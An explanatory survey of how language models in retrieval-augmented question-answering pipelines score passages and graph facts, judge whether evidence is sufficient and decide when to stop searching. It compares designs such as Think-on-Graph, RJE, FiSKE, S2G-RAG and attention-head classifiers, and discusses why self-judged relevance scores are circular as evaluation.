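# Language models as judges of their own retrieval: relevance scoring, stopping decisions and their reliability

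## How a retrieval pipeline judges its own facts and answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using text or facts fetched from an outside source, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, as well as what it learned in training. The simplest pipelines search once and then answer. That fails when the useful search needs a name that only an earlier search can supply. Pipelines for these "multi-hop" questions retrieve in rounds, and after each round some component has to determine which passages are relevant and whether to search again.

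In many pipelines, the model that writes the answer also scores the evidence or decides whether to accept the answer. This is called self-judging, and the term also covers judging by another model from the same family. An external judge can be a person, a model from a different family, a trained classifier, or a fixed rule such as "always run five rounds".

### One question, round by round

The question "Where was the director of *La La Land* born?" doesn't name the director, Damien Chazelle, so a pipeline may have to identify him before it can find his birthplace, Providence, Rhode Island. *Stop-RAG* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) divides the usual retrieval loop into writing a search query, retrieving and selecting documents, and drafting an intermediate answer. The pipeline repeats these steps until it stops or reaches a limit on rounds.

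In round one the model writes a query such as "director of La La Land". The search engine returns perhaps ten passages, and a reranker (a model that reorders passages by predicted relevance) may sort them. The judge then gives each passage a relevance score, which rates how well it bears on the question. The film's article names Chazelle and should score high. An article on the history of film musicals should score low, and the pipeline drops it. The model then drafts an answer. No passage so far gives a birthplace, but the film's article mentions Los Angeles, and a weak model might well write "Los Angeles". The pipeline then makes the stopping decision, which is whether to answer now or search again, and here it should search again.

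In round two, the model has a name and searches for "Damien Chazelle birthplace". It retrieves a biography and changes its draft answer to "Providence, Rhode Island". The pipeline should then stop. A third round could confirm the answer or add other text that obscures it.

In *TASR*, Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues (2026) traced an early wrong draft of this kind, on a question about a 1979 Shakespeare film featuring the poet who wrote "Whale Nation". Their system ranks the paragraphs once and shows the model one more each round, without issuing a second query. The model first saw only the paragraph on the poet, Heathcote Williams, and answered "Titus Andronicus". The next paragraph described the 1979 film of *The Tempest*, and the model switched to the correct title and kept it in round three.

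The order of steps varies between systems. In the pipeline from *Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model drafts an answer before retrieving anything, so it can answer an easy question without searching.

### Relevance, sufficiency and correctness

The loop involves three easily confused judgments: whether a single passage is relevant to the question, whether everything gathered so far is sufficient to answer it, and whether the answer is correct.

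Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, complained that earlier work used "relevant" for anything from a passage containing the answer to one merely on the same topic. They defined a question and its context as sufficient if and only if there is an answer that is plausible given the information in the context. For a birthplace question, a plausible answer has to be a location. The definition doesn't depend on the true answer, so a pipeline can apply it to live questions, where nobody has supplied one. A context can therefore be sufficient even when its information is wrong.

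A context can be insufficient because it is ambiguous. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

The film question can show each judgment holding while the other two fail:

- **Relevant only.** After round one the pipeline holds the film's article. The article is relevant, but the evidence is insufficient and the draft, "Los Angeles", is wrong.
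- **Sufficient only.** Suppose the pipeline has found a biography that mistakenly puts Chazelle's birth in Boston, and the judge is now scoring a new passage about jazz clubs. The evidence as a whole is sufficient, the passage under review is irrelevant, and the answer "Boston" is wrong.
- **Correct only.** The search returns nothing but articles on film musicals, and the model answers "Providence" because its training data contained the fact.

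(The independence isn't complete. A body of evidence can hardly be sufficient unless at least one passage in it is relevant.)

In 2024, Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 35–62% of questions whose context was insufficient. They attributed most of these answers to facts the models had learned in training. Other cases were yes/no questions, which a guess gets right half the time, or questions where the context supplied one missing link and the model supplied the rest. Some were labelling errors by Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged whether each context was sufficient and had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test examples. Models also gave some wrong answers when the context was sufficient, sometimes because they failed to combine facts that were all present, and sometimes because the source contradicted the reference answer.

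A judge that accurately recognises when the retrieved text is sufficient can still stop on a wrong answer, and one that requires sufficiency before stopping will make the pipeline search for support it doesn't need. Builders also differ over whether sufficiency or correctness should decide when to stop. Park and colleagues test sufficiency by prompting the model to identify what information the question requires and whether any is missing. Yang, Zeng and colleagues call their separately trained judge a sufficiency check, but they trained it on examples labelled by whether the retrieval path reached the correct answer.

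### Ways of asking for a relevance score

A judge can look at passages one at a time, in pairs, or as a list.

In pointwise scoring the prompt holds the question and one passage. A common wording, which *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025) reprints, is "Does the passage answer the query?" with "Yes" or "No" as the permitted replies. A hundred passages take a hundred calls. The judge can return several kinds of output:

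- **A label.** Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, used both a two-way label and a scale running from 0, "Non-relevant", to 3, "Perfectly relevant".
- **A written number**, such as a rating from 1 to 5 that the model spells out in its reply.
- **A token probability.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software can read off the figure for "Yes" or "No" without asking the model to describe its confidence.

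*Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) gives one standard way to turn a model's "Yes" and "No" probabilities into a score. The score is 1 + p(Yes) if the model outputs "Yes" and 1 − p(No) if it outputs "No". For example, a "Yes" at probability 0.9 scores 1.9, and a "No" at 0.7 scores 0.3. Every "Yes" passage therefore ranks above every "No" passage, and the probabilities determine the order within each group. Token probabilities give finer grades than labels, but some commercial interfaces return only text.

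The weak point of pointwise scoring is that it needs scores to be comparable across passages. If a score of 0.8 reflects a different chance of relevance for a short passage than for a long one, sorting by score gives a bad order. *RLPO* (2026) points out that scoring each passage in isolation also misses redundancy. Five passages stating the same fact may all score high and crowd out the one that supplies the next hop.

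In pairwise scoring, the prompt contains two passages and the model picks the more relevant one. Models can favour whichever passage comes first or second, so Qin and colleagues run each comparison twice with the order swapped. A passage wins if both replies pick it, and conflicting replies count as a tie. Each passage gets one point per win and half a point per tie. This method doesn't need scores that are comparable across prompts, but the number of calls grows quickly. A hundred passages make 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 calls with both orders. Sorting algorithms need far fewer calls because they skip most pairs.

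In listwise scoring, the model receives many numbered passages and returns the numbers in order of relevance. *ListK* (2026) notes that this is efficient because one reply carries information about many pairwise comparisons, but warns that general-purpose models do it poorly and that their rankings tend to follow the input order. In 2023, replies were often unusable because models left passages out, repeated them or refused the task. Qin and colleagues could use very few of the lists they got from FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model.

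Longer context windows now let a language model compare a whole pool of candidate passages at once. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models all the remaining candidates on each call and asked for the best and the worst, which ranks 100 passages in 50 calls. An older method, which compares three passages at a time and sorts the results, needed about 123 calls just to find the top ten. But the whole-pool method used roughly 255,000 tokens per question against the older method's 69,000, because the model re-reads the remaining pool on every call. The number of calls alone can therefore be a misleading measure of computation, though the comparison isn't quite like for like because the whole-pool method also produced a full ranking.

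### How researchers mark the answers

Most studies of these pipelines use questions with short reference answers and report two scores, which *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind an early reading-comprehension test, defines. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 measures word overlap:

F1 = 2 × (words shared) ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

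If the reference is "Providence, Rhode Island", the answer "Providence" shares one word with it and gets an F1 of 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.5. "Rhode Island" gets 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8, although most people would call it the worse answer. Both get zero for exact match. When *SQuAD* scored one human answer against the others, people got only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, mostly because they included or left out inessential words. Small differences in these scores may therefore not mean that one pipeline answers better than another.

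Three datasets recur throughout the research:

- **HotpotQA**, from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote after reading pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, and in its most common form each question comes with those two paragraphs mixed among eight distractors.
- **2WikiMultihopQA**, from Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, has 192,606 questions that software generated from templates, Wikipedia text and the Wikidata database, many of them about films and their directors.
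- **MuSiQue**, from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, has about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, built by chaining single-hop questions so that each step needs the answer to the one before.

MuSiQue was a reaction to shortcuts in HotpotQA. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model is meant to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but only one person in the supplied paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so it can skip that hop. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a model that gets each hop right with probability p gets k hops right with probability at most p^k, which is about 0.41 for p = 0.8 and four hops. A shortcut straight to the last hop doesn't get harder as the chain grows. A pipeline that stops early on a question with a shortcut may therefore be right to do so, and its judge will look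 better than it is. MuSiQue is the harder test, but 1,252 of its 2,417 answerable validation questions have only two hops, by the count in *ConRAG* (2026).

### Why the answering model gets the job, and what its mistakes cost

The case for self-judging is mostly practical. It needs no training data and no second model to host, and a builder can add it to an existing pipeline by writing a prompt. Yang and colleagues, who prefer a separate trained judge, acknowledge that this flexibility explains its popularity. Because the judgment is ordinary text, self-judging also works with commercial models whose weights are closed. It can also add very little computation, since the model has to read the evidence anyway to draft an answer, and one call can return both the draft and the judgment. Kieback and colleagues get an answer, a 1–5 confidence rating and the token probabilities from a single call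 per round.

A pipeline can stop retrieving too early or too late, errors that Yang and colleagues call over-confidence and over-retrieval. Stopping early with a wrong answer that another round might have fixed is an unsafe stop. Retrieved text may encourage unsafe stops. When Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro retrieved passages, the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 100% to 18.6%, and many of the new answers were wrong.

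Stopping too late uses more calls, time and money, and it brings in distracting text. Park and colleagues measured the second effect in 2025 with Llama-3.1-8B on 2WikiMultihopQA. When the model chose when to stop, it ran five rounds on average and found 79% of the supporting documents, and 55% of what it fetched was supporting material. When it ran all ten rounds, it found 88% of the supporting documents, but only 21% of what it fetched was supporting material.

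Kieback and colleagues give a rough sense of how the two errors compare. They averaged F1 over three open-weight models (Qwen 3.6-27B, Devstral-Small-2-24B and Gemma-4-31B) on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA:

| Stopping point | Average F1 | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| Always after 1 round | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| Always after 3 rounds | 54.0 | 3.00 |
| Always after 5 rounds | 60.5 | 5.00 |
| At the first correct answer | 65.3 | 1.61 |

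The one-round figure is low partly because one round reveals only one paragraph, and these questions usually need two. The last row is an ideal that no working pipeline can reach, because it requires the reference answers. It beats five full rounds by almost five points, so on some questions the models had the right answer and lost it as they read more text. Even so, on these figures stopping too early loses many more points than stopping too late. An unsure judge should probably keep searching, at least until the expense of extra calls outweighs the harm of a wrong answer.

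## Designs for scoring facts and deciding when to stop

A knowledge graph is a database of facts in which each fact, called a triple, links two entities by a relation. The triples that answer the Chazelle question would be (*La La Land*, director, Damien Chazelle) and (Damien Chazelle, place of birth, Providence). Graphs are a good place to start because each candidate fact is short, which makes its score easy to interpret. A famous person or city can have a very large number of relations, each leading to further entities. After two or three hops there are far more facts than a model can usefully read, so a pipeline needs scores to select among them.

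Most of the graph experiments below use two sets of questions about Freebase, a large general-purpose graph. WebQSP questions need at most two hops, and the harder ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) need up to four. Accuracy here means exact match on the system's top answer.

### Think-on-Graph: one model prunes, checks and answers

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, gave every judgment to the answering model. Their system works in rounds:

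1. The model picks out the entities that the question names.
2. Software looks up every relation attached to those entities, and the model keeps the three most promising.
3. Software follows the chosen relations to new entities. The model scores these and keeps the best three paths.
4. The model reads the three paths and judges whether they are adequate for an answer. If so, it answers. If not, it starts another round from the new entities.

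After three rounds without a positive verdict, the model answers from what it learned in training and ignores the graph.

In one of their examples, the question is which party holds the majority in the country where Canberra is located. In the first round, the model kept the relations "capital of", "country" and "territory", which led to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. Exploring further, it found the triple (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese). The graph had no "majority party" relation, so the model supplied Albanese's party from memory and answered correctly. These paths were insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition because they don't include a party. So when the model judges paths "adequate", it is judging them together with what it already knows.

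With GPT-4, the system answered 82.6% of WebQSP questions correctly, compared with 67.3% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step without the graph. Without any training, the system beat all earlier methods on six of nine datasets.

Sun, Xu and colleagues also measured how much the model's scoring contributes. On 1,000 questions from each dataset, they replaced ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) as the pruner with BM25, a formula based on shared words, and with SentenceBERT, a small model that compares sentence meanings:

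| Pruner | CWQ accuracy | WebQSP accuracy | Maximum model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.8% | 76.2% | 22 |
| SentenceBERT | 51.7% | 66.3% | 4 |
| BM25 | 51.4% | 58.7% | 4 |

With N paths and D rounds, the model makes up to 2ND pruning calls, D adequacy checks and one call for the answer, or up to 22 calls when N and D are both 3. The pruners that need less compute avoid the 2ND pruning calls.

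Using the model's scores instead of simple text matching raised accuracy by between 7 and 17.5 points, which is good evidence for self-judging. But text matching is a weak baseline because it measures only resemblance to the question. For example, "prime minister" leads to the answer but doesn't much resemble "majority party" in the question.

The evidence for scoring entities is more mixed than the evidence for scoring relations. A variant of the system picks entities at random and has the model score only the relations. With ChatGPT, it reached 59.2% on the CWQ sample and 75.1% on the WebQSP sample, almost the same as the full system. On GrailQA, another Freebase dataset, it reached 56.4%, compared with 68.7% for the full system, though with GPT-4 the gap was only 1.1 points. The variant also omits the intermediate entities from what the model sees when it answers, so some of the GrailQA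 loss may not be due to the change in scoring.

### RJE: judge first, explore only if necessary

Think-on-Graph starts every question with a computationally heavy exploration, even questions that one good lookup would answer. RJE (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which stands for retrieval, judgment and exploration, puts exploration last.

In the retrieval stage, a small trained model finds candidate paths through the graph, and a second small model ranks them and keeps the top ten. Both are versions of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The ranker learns from pairs of paths, one that contains a correct answer and one that doesn't, by minimising this loss:

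loss = max(0, score of the wrong path − score of the right path + margin)

The loss reaches zero once the right path outscores the wrong one by the margin, which was 1.0 for WebQSP and 0.8 for CWQ. Nobody has to write the labels by hand, but some will be misleading because a path can run through the correct answer by coincidence.

In the judgment stage, the answering model reads the ten paths and decides whether it can answer the question. If it can, it answers in the same call. Otherwise, it begins exploration by splitting the question into one sub-question per named entity, selecting entities on the retrieved paths where information is missing, and searching outward from them. After each round, it checks again whether it can answer, for up to two rounds on WebQSP and four on CWQ. If it reaches the limit, it answers from the accumulated paths and its own knowledge.

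With GPT-4o-mini, RJE scored 77.1% on CWQ, against 65.4% for Think-on-Graph with the same model. RJE averaged 7.9 model calls per question, while Think-on-Graph averaged 22.6, slightly more than its supposed maximum. The gain was far larger with the small model Llama-3.2-3B, which went from 17.6% to 62.9% on CWQ, presumably because the trained ranker took over work that the small model did badly.

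The results also allow a rough estimate of how often early answers were correct. With DeepSeek-V3 on WebQSP, the system answered 77.7% of all questions correctly at the judgment stage and sent 19.7% on to exploration. The remaining 2.6% were answered early and wrong, so about 3% of early answers were wrong. On the harder questions in CWQ, the same judge with the same prompt answered roughly half early. Total accuracy was 78.2%, of which exploration contributed 35.6 points and early answers 42.6. If "roughly half" means 50%, about 15% of early answers were wrong.

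An example from Lin and colleagues shows how an early stop can go wrong. The question was which office "was held from March 19, 1790" and was part of Abraham Lincoln's political experience. Without the ranker, the retrieved paths mentioned the presidency and the Illinois legislature. The model judged them sufficient and answered "President". With the ranker, the paths also included "United States Representative", and the model chose this, the reference answer. Better retrieval corrected the answer, but the model judged the evidence sufficient both times even though neither set of paths contained the date. It was right the second time only because it supplied the date itself.

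### A checklist of clues

*Fine-grained Stateful Knowledge Exploration* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents FiSKE, a system that does not ask the model whether it has enough information. FiSKE first has the model turn the question into a list of clues. For example, "What is the population of the capital of China?" becomes "China", "capital" and "population". Software then looks for clues that exactly match the names of entities in the graph and starts exploring from those entities.

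In each round, the model scores the available relations from 0 to 10 against the remaining clues, then scores the entities they lead to in the same way. One example in the prompt is a question about the president of the country whose main spoken language was Brahui in 1980. The relation "main country" gets a 9 because it matches the clue "country", and unrelated relations get 0. The system records each match and crosses the clue off, so it doesn't search for the same thing twice.

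A fixed rule determines when retrieval stops. A path is complete when every clue has a match, and the system drops any path that can't match its next clue. If no path is complete, the model receives no facts from the graph and answers from its own knowledge.

This last step helped a lot, even though it looks wasteful. With Llama-3-8B on the WebQuestions dataset, the system found at least one correct answer for 70.3% of questions. The figure fell to 58.4% when Tao and colleagues passed the model whatever triples they had found, complete or not, so partial evidence was worse than none for this model.

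FiSKE's headline result is on one-hop true/false questions about a graph of online courses. With GPT-4, FiSKE scored 94.4% using an average of 5.2 model calls, while Think-on-Graph scored 54.3% using 22.6. Part of the difference in scores may come from a 30-call cap, which the researchers imposed after Think-on-Graph made hundreds of calls on some questions.

The rule depends on the quality of the checklist. Adding an irrelevant clue meant that no path could match every clue, so the system fell back on the model's memory and its WebQSP score dropped from 70.8% to 62.1%, the same as the model's score without the graph. When GPT-3.5 wrote the clues and Llama-3-8B matched them, the score was 80.6%, close to the 83.1% when GPT-3.5 did both. Most of the smaller model's errors therefore came from listing the clues rather than matching them.

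A full checklist also doesn't guarantee that the evidence answers the question. A person and a film may be connected because the person directed it, wrote it or acted in it, and all three paths can match the same clues. Tao and colleagues suspect this is why FiSKE did no better than Think-on-Graph on multi-hop questions about a dense agricultural graph, where each found a correct answer only about 10% of the time.

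### Learning when to stop from rewards

By 2026, researchers were also training the answering model to handle the whole search. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (Sun, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama-3.1-8B one tool, which returns the facts adjacent to a list of entities. On each turn the model either calls the tool or writes its final answer, which ends the search. The system has no separate step for scoring the facts and no prompt for judging whether they are sufficient.

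The model first learned from examples by a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which could see the database query that leads to the correct answer. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that multiplies three factors:

reward = valid format (0 or 1) × correct answer (0 or 1) × efficiency

efficiency = max(0.3, 1 − 0.05 × excess calls)

Calls count as excess once they pass a threshold set for each dataset. If the threshold is five, a correct answer after seven calls earns 0.9, and a wrong answer earns nothing regardless of the number of calls. Training therefore favours early stops only when the answer is right. A run must also include at least one search to count as validly formatted, so the model can't simply answer from memory.

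The trained model scored 88.7% on CWQ, against 69.5% for Think-on-Graph with GPT-4, but it had trained on 8,700 CWQ questions, while Think-on-Graph had trained on none. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of searches for correctly answered WebQSP questions from 2.68 to 2.28. Accuracy rose too, so the model wasn't saving searches by giving up on hard questions.

### From graphs to text

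*Think-on-Graph 2.0* (2024), the successor to *Think-on-Graph*, also uses documents. The model still scores relations and drops the low-scoring ones, but the system then uses text about the connected entities to choose among those entities. Text-only pipelines have no relations to prune, so the judge has to score whole passages, and it can't list what remains unexplored.

Much of the later work follows two designs from 2023, FLARE and Self-RAG. FLARE monitors the probabilities of the tokens that the model is writing and triggers a search when they fall below a threshold. For example, if the model has written "Chazelle was born in" and gives no city a high probability, FLARE searches for the birthplace. Self-RAG instead fine-tunes the answering model to write special "reflection tokens" among its ordinary words. These tokens indicate whether to retrieve and how the model rates its own output,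 and the pipeline acts on them.

Recent tests of Self-RAG have given conflicting results. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *S2G-RAG*, ran it with Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA and got an F1 of 29.6, below the 35.3 for a single ordinary retrieval. FLARE got 28.0. Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, reported 50.3 for Self-RAG with GPT-4.1-mini, above the 41.1 for a single retrieval. They don't explain how they reproduced Self-RAG's special training in GPT-4.1-mini, so the two papers may have tested rather different systems. Both papers also used Self-RAG as a baseline for the researchers' own method, and a system rarely gets its most careful tuning when it is a baseline.

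### A pool of evidence under one model's control

The design from Dong and colleagues, published in April 2026, is about as pure a case of self-judging as exists for text. One model splits the question into sub-questions, and a search engine returns five documents for each. The model then converts every document into a short record with four fields:

- a relevance label, which is "Supportive", "Contextual" or "Irrelevant"
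- a summary of the document
- the information in it that bears on the question, if any
- a confidence score for the relevance label

All the records go into a pool that persists from round to round. Irrelevant documents also stay in the pool, as a record of failed searches. The same model then reads the pool and judges whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the model identifies the gaps, any conflicts between sources, and the directions to avoid, and uses these to write a new query.

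The loop ends when the model declares the evidence sufficient and coherent, or after five rounds. After the fifth round, the model makes one more judgment and may decline to answer. The model reads the confidence scores, but no numerical threshold applies to them, so its written decision to stop follows no fixed standard.

With GPT-4.1-mini, the system reached an F1 of 61.3 on HotpotQA and 64.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Self-RAG, the next best method by F1, scored 50.3 on both. A sixth round added almost nothing. Keeping the irrelevant records raised F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA by about three points, and converting documents into records raised it by seven.

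These results support the design as a whole but provide little evidence of how well the model judges. Dong and colleagues don't report how often the model stopped too early or declined a question it could have answered. The share of "Supportive" records in the pool rises with each round, which they take as confirmation that the evidence is improving. But this reasoning is circular, because it evaluates the system by relevance labels that the same model wrote. If the model overrates passages, the share will rise whether or not the evidence gets better.

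### S2G-RAG: a flag and a list of what is missing

In S2G ("structured sufficiency and gap"), Li, Zou and colleagues separated the judge, a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, from the answering model, Llama-3-8B. At each turn the judge reads the question and the evidence so far, and returns a flag marking the evidence as sufficient or insufficient. If it is insufficient, the judge also lists the missing items, each with a category, a target, a "slot" for the type of fact, and a short description.

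One example question asks whom Fredric Rieders testified against, adding that this person killed as many as 60 patients and is serving three life terms in Florence, Colorado. Before any search, the judge reported a missing relation, with "Fredric Rieders" as the target and "testified_against" as the slot. The pipeline added those words to the original question and ran its first search, which found an article connecting Rieders with the serial killer Michael Swango. The judge then requested Swango's sentence, the second search found the three life terms, and the judge set the flag to "sufficient". The first search had already found the answer, Michael Swango, and the second checked the remaining clue.

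Between searches, Llama-3-8B chooses which sentences to keep from the six retrieved documents. It returns only sentence numbers, and software copies the text, so the model can't invent evidence at this step. After four retrieval rounds, the pipeline produces an answer regardless of the flag's value.

The judge must decide from the supplied text alone. The instructions for labelling its training data require the labelling model to mark the evidence insufficient unless the text clearly supports the answer, even if the model already knows the answer. RJE's Lincoln paths should have failed under this rule because they lacked the date. The rule bars the judge from using its background knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge.

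To train the judge, Li, Zou and colleagues ran the pipeline on training questions with an untrained judge and saved a snapshot of the evidence at every round. They had GPT-4o-mini label each snapshot as sufficient or insufficient, then discarded labels that clearly conflicted with whether the pipeline had found the right articles. This left 2,804 examples, split almost evenly between the two labels. Because the snapshots come from real runs, they contain the repetition and irrelevant text that the judge will receive in use.

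On HotpotQA, the system scored an F1 of 56.5, compared with 43.3 for SIM-RAG, the pipeline from *Knowing You Don't Know*. It scored 50.8 with an untrained judge, so training the judge added 5.7 points. Without a judge, it scored 37.6. Only part of the drop from removing the judge is due to losing the stopping decision, because the system also loses the list of missing items that guides each search.

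Li, Zou and colleagues also checked the flag directly. They counted evidence as sufficient if the pipeline had retrieved every article that HotpotQA lists as support. By that standard, the judge wrongly marked evidence as sufficient in 6.4% of cases and wrongly marked it as insufficient in 31.6%. It therefore errs toward continuing, which is better if stopping early does more harm than stopping late. The standard is imperfect because the pipeline may find the right article but fail to keep the crucial sentence. An "insufficient" verdict is then correct but counts as an error.

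A cautious judge can't rescue a failed search. One question asks for a national historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. The judge reported insufficient evidence in all four rounds, and it was right, since the article on the expected answer, Valhalla Highlands Historic District, never turned up. The pipeline then had to answer, and it named the Cold Spring Historic District. The evidence-pool design could have declined at this point. In S2G-RAG the judge's doubts have no effect once the budget runs out. (Researchers have also added an S2G-style judge to Search-R1, a model trained to query a search engine.)

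### Reading sufficiency from attention heads

All the designs so far, apart from FLARE, depend on something that a model writes or on a rule applied to it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Stop*, looked for the signal inside the model. An attention head is one of many small components that determine which earlier words the model draws on as it processes text. The researchers fed models a question and a steadily growing portion of a text, and recorded the activity of each head as a list of numbers, x. For each head they trained a simple classifier:

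probability that the text so far is sufficient = σ(θ · x)

Here θ is a list of learned weights, θ · x is the weighted sum of the head's activity, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Some heads predicted sufficiency much better than others. The final system uses the five best heads and averages the predictions of several classifiers. It reads the text in steps of 10% and stops when the average passes a threshold.

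They compared this with simply asking the model whether it had enough information. The score is again called F1, but here it applies to yes/no verdicts and combines the share of "sufficient" verdicts that are right with the share of truly sufficient texts that the judge recognises.

| Model | Asking the model | Reading attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.6 | 88.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 69.7 | 89.8 |
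| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 91.1 |

About half the test cases were sufficient, so a judge that always answers "sufficient" would score about 67. The 1B model scored lower than that when asked, although its attention heads carried a clear signal. Small models apparently encode that the answer is present but can't reliably output that judgment. The gap between the models' answers and the attention signal shrinks from 36 points to 8 as the models grow, and may be even smaller in the much stronger models of late 2026.

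On texts of ordinary length, the method cut the amount of text processed by a factor of 1.33, and average accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.2%. Better detection of sufficiency didn't always produce better answers. On long texts with Qwen2.5-14B, asking the model whether the text was sufficient gave 37.6% accuracy and using its attention heads gave 36.5%, compared with 35.0% for reading everything. Asking was slower, at 10.5 seconds per question against 8.1.

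The method stops a model from reading further in a text it already has. It doesn't control rounds of retrieval. In these tests the text always contained the answer, so the classifier only had to detect when the model had read past it. A retrieval pipeline may never find the answer, and training on texts that always contain it does little to prepare a classifier for that case.

### Who judges, and what the judge reads

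| Design | Who scores the evidence | Who or what decides to stop | Signal for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | Answering model | Answering model | Written verdict on the paths |
| RJE | Trained ranker, then answering model | Answering model | Written verdict on the paths |
| FiSKE | Answering model | Fixed rule | Every clue has a match |
| Search-on-Graph-R1 | No separate scoring | Tuned answering model | Choice to answer instead of search |
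| FLARE | No separate scoring | Fixed rule | Token probabilities |
| Self-RAG | Tuned answering model | Tuned answering model | Reflection tokens |
| Evidence pool | Answering model | Answering model | Written verdict on the pool |
| S2G-RAG | Answering model picks sentences | Smaller tuned model | Sufficiency flag |
| Attention-head classifiers | No separate scoring | Trained classifier | Internal activity of the model |

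Self-judging and external judging overlap more than the table suggests, because in several designs an outside rule or classifier makes the decision using evidence from the answering model. FiSKE stops by a fixed rule, but the rule counts matches made by the answering model, including any mistaken ones. FLARE's threshold depends on the answering model's probabilities, and *TASR* uses both probabilities and the model's stated confidence. The attention-head classifiers are separate from the model but use only its internal activity as input.

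S2G-RAG's judge is a separate model with its own training, but it still counts as self-judging because the judge and the answering model are both Llamas. Li, Zou and colleagues also tried a judge built on Qwen-3-4B, from a different family, and got similar accuracy. The judge's training seems to have mattered more than its family, at least for this task. SIM-RAG and Stop-RAG also train a separate judge, while Adaptive-RAG uses a classifier to estimate a question's difficulty before retrieval begins.

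A builder's access to the model limits which signals they can use. A written verdict needs only a text reply, while using attention heads requires access to the model's weights. Reflection tokens and learned stopping require training the answering model, and a builder may have to repeat that training whenever a better model comes out.

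## What reasoning alone shows about self-judging

Some limits of self-judging follow from the structure of the pipelines, and they apply to strong models as well as weak ones. A model can't use its own scores to confirm its choice of passages. Its approval of an answer means little if it would have made the same mistake. Every extra round also gives it another chance to wrongly decide to stop. Arithmetic can show how large these effects could be, but only experiments can measure the actual rates.

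### Circularity

Suppose a search engine returns 100 passages, a model scores them all, and the pipeline keeps the ten with the highest scores. A researcher then measures the precision of this selection (the share of the ten that are relevant), using the same model's scores to label the passages. If all ten clear the threshold for "relevant", the measured precision is 100%, whether human readers would accept all ten passages or only four.

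This assumes that the two sets of scores are identical. A different prompt or randomness in the model's output could bring the figure below 100%, but the drop would measure the model's inconsistency, not how many passages a person would accept.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) compares self-judging to a hypothetical test of BM25, a word-matching formula. If researchers defined BM25's top ten documents as the relevant ones, BM25 would get perfect precision, but nobody would take that as evidence of its quality.

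The argument comes from a debate over whether language models can replace the people who label passages for search engine tests. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) asked why anyone with a good automatic judge wouldn't also use it to produce the ranking. They warned that a judge used for both would overrate its own ranking, possibly giving it a perfect score, and might penalise methods such as BM25 that estimate relevance very differently.

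*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because both predict which documents are relevant. One could swap the roles and grade the assessor against the search engine's output. A score therefore measures how closely a system matches the answer key, and no system can be measured as better than the key. Suppose ten passages are truly relevant, but the key omits two of them and includes two irrelevant ones. A ranker that finds all ten relevant passages scores 80%, while one that copies the key's mistakes scores 100%. Human keys also impose a ceiling, but Soboroff accepts that one because search engines have traditionally aimed for human performance.

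Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, also see no fundamental difference between judging and reranking. To simulate the consequences, they took the entries to the 2024 RAG track of TREC, an evaluation of search systems, and reranked each one using labels from UMBRELA, a judge built on GPT-4o. They then scored the reranked entries with the same labels. Twelve entries scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure that reaches 1 when the most relevant passages come first. With human labels, those twelve scored 0.68 to 0.72.

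If judging and ranking are the same task, a reranker should also make a decent judge. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, using rerankers that output "true" or "false" for each passage. One of them, Rank1-7B, matched or slightly beat UMBRELA's agreement with human assessors on two of five yearly test sets and came close on a third. This supports the claim of Soboroff, Clarke and Dietz fairly well, though UMBRELA was ahead on the other three sets.

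Faggioli and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that the judge may be too expensive to use as a ranker, so the two will differ in practice. They note that this fails when the expensive model reranks only a few documents, as it does in most self-judging pipelines. The second is that the judge may have information the ranker lacks. If people supply that information, the evaluation still depends on human work, and if software collects it, the ranker could presumably collect it too. On similar grounds, Soboroff makes an exception for a model tuned on human labels for the test questions, which could fairly evaluate systems that haven't seen those labels.

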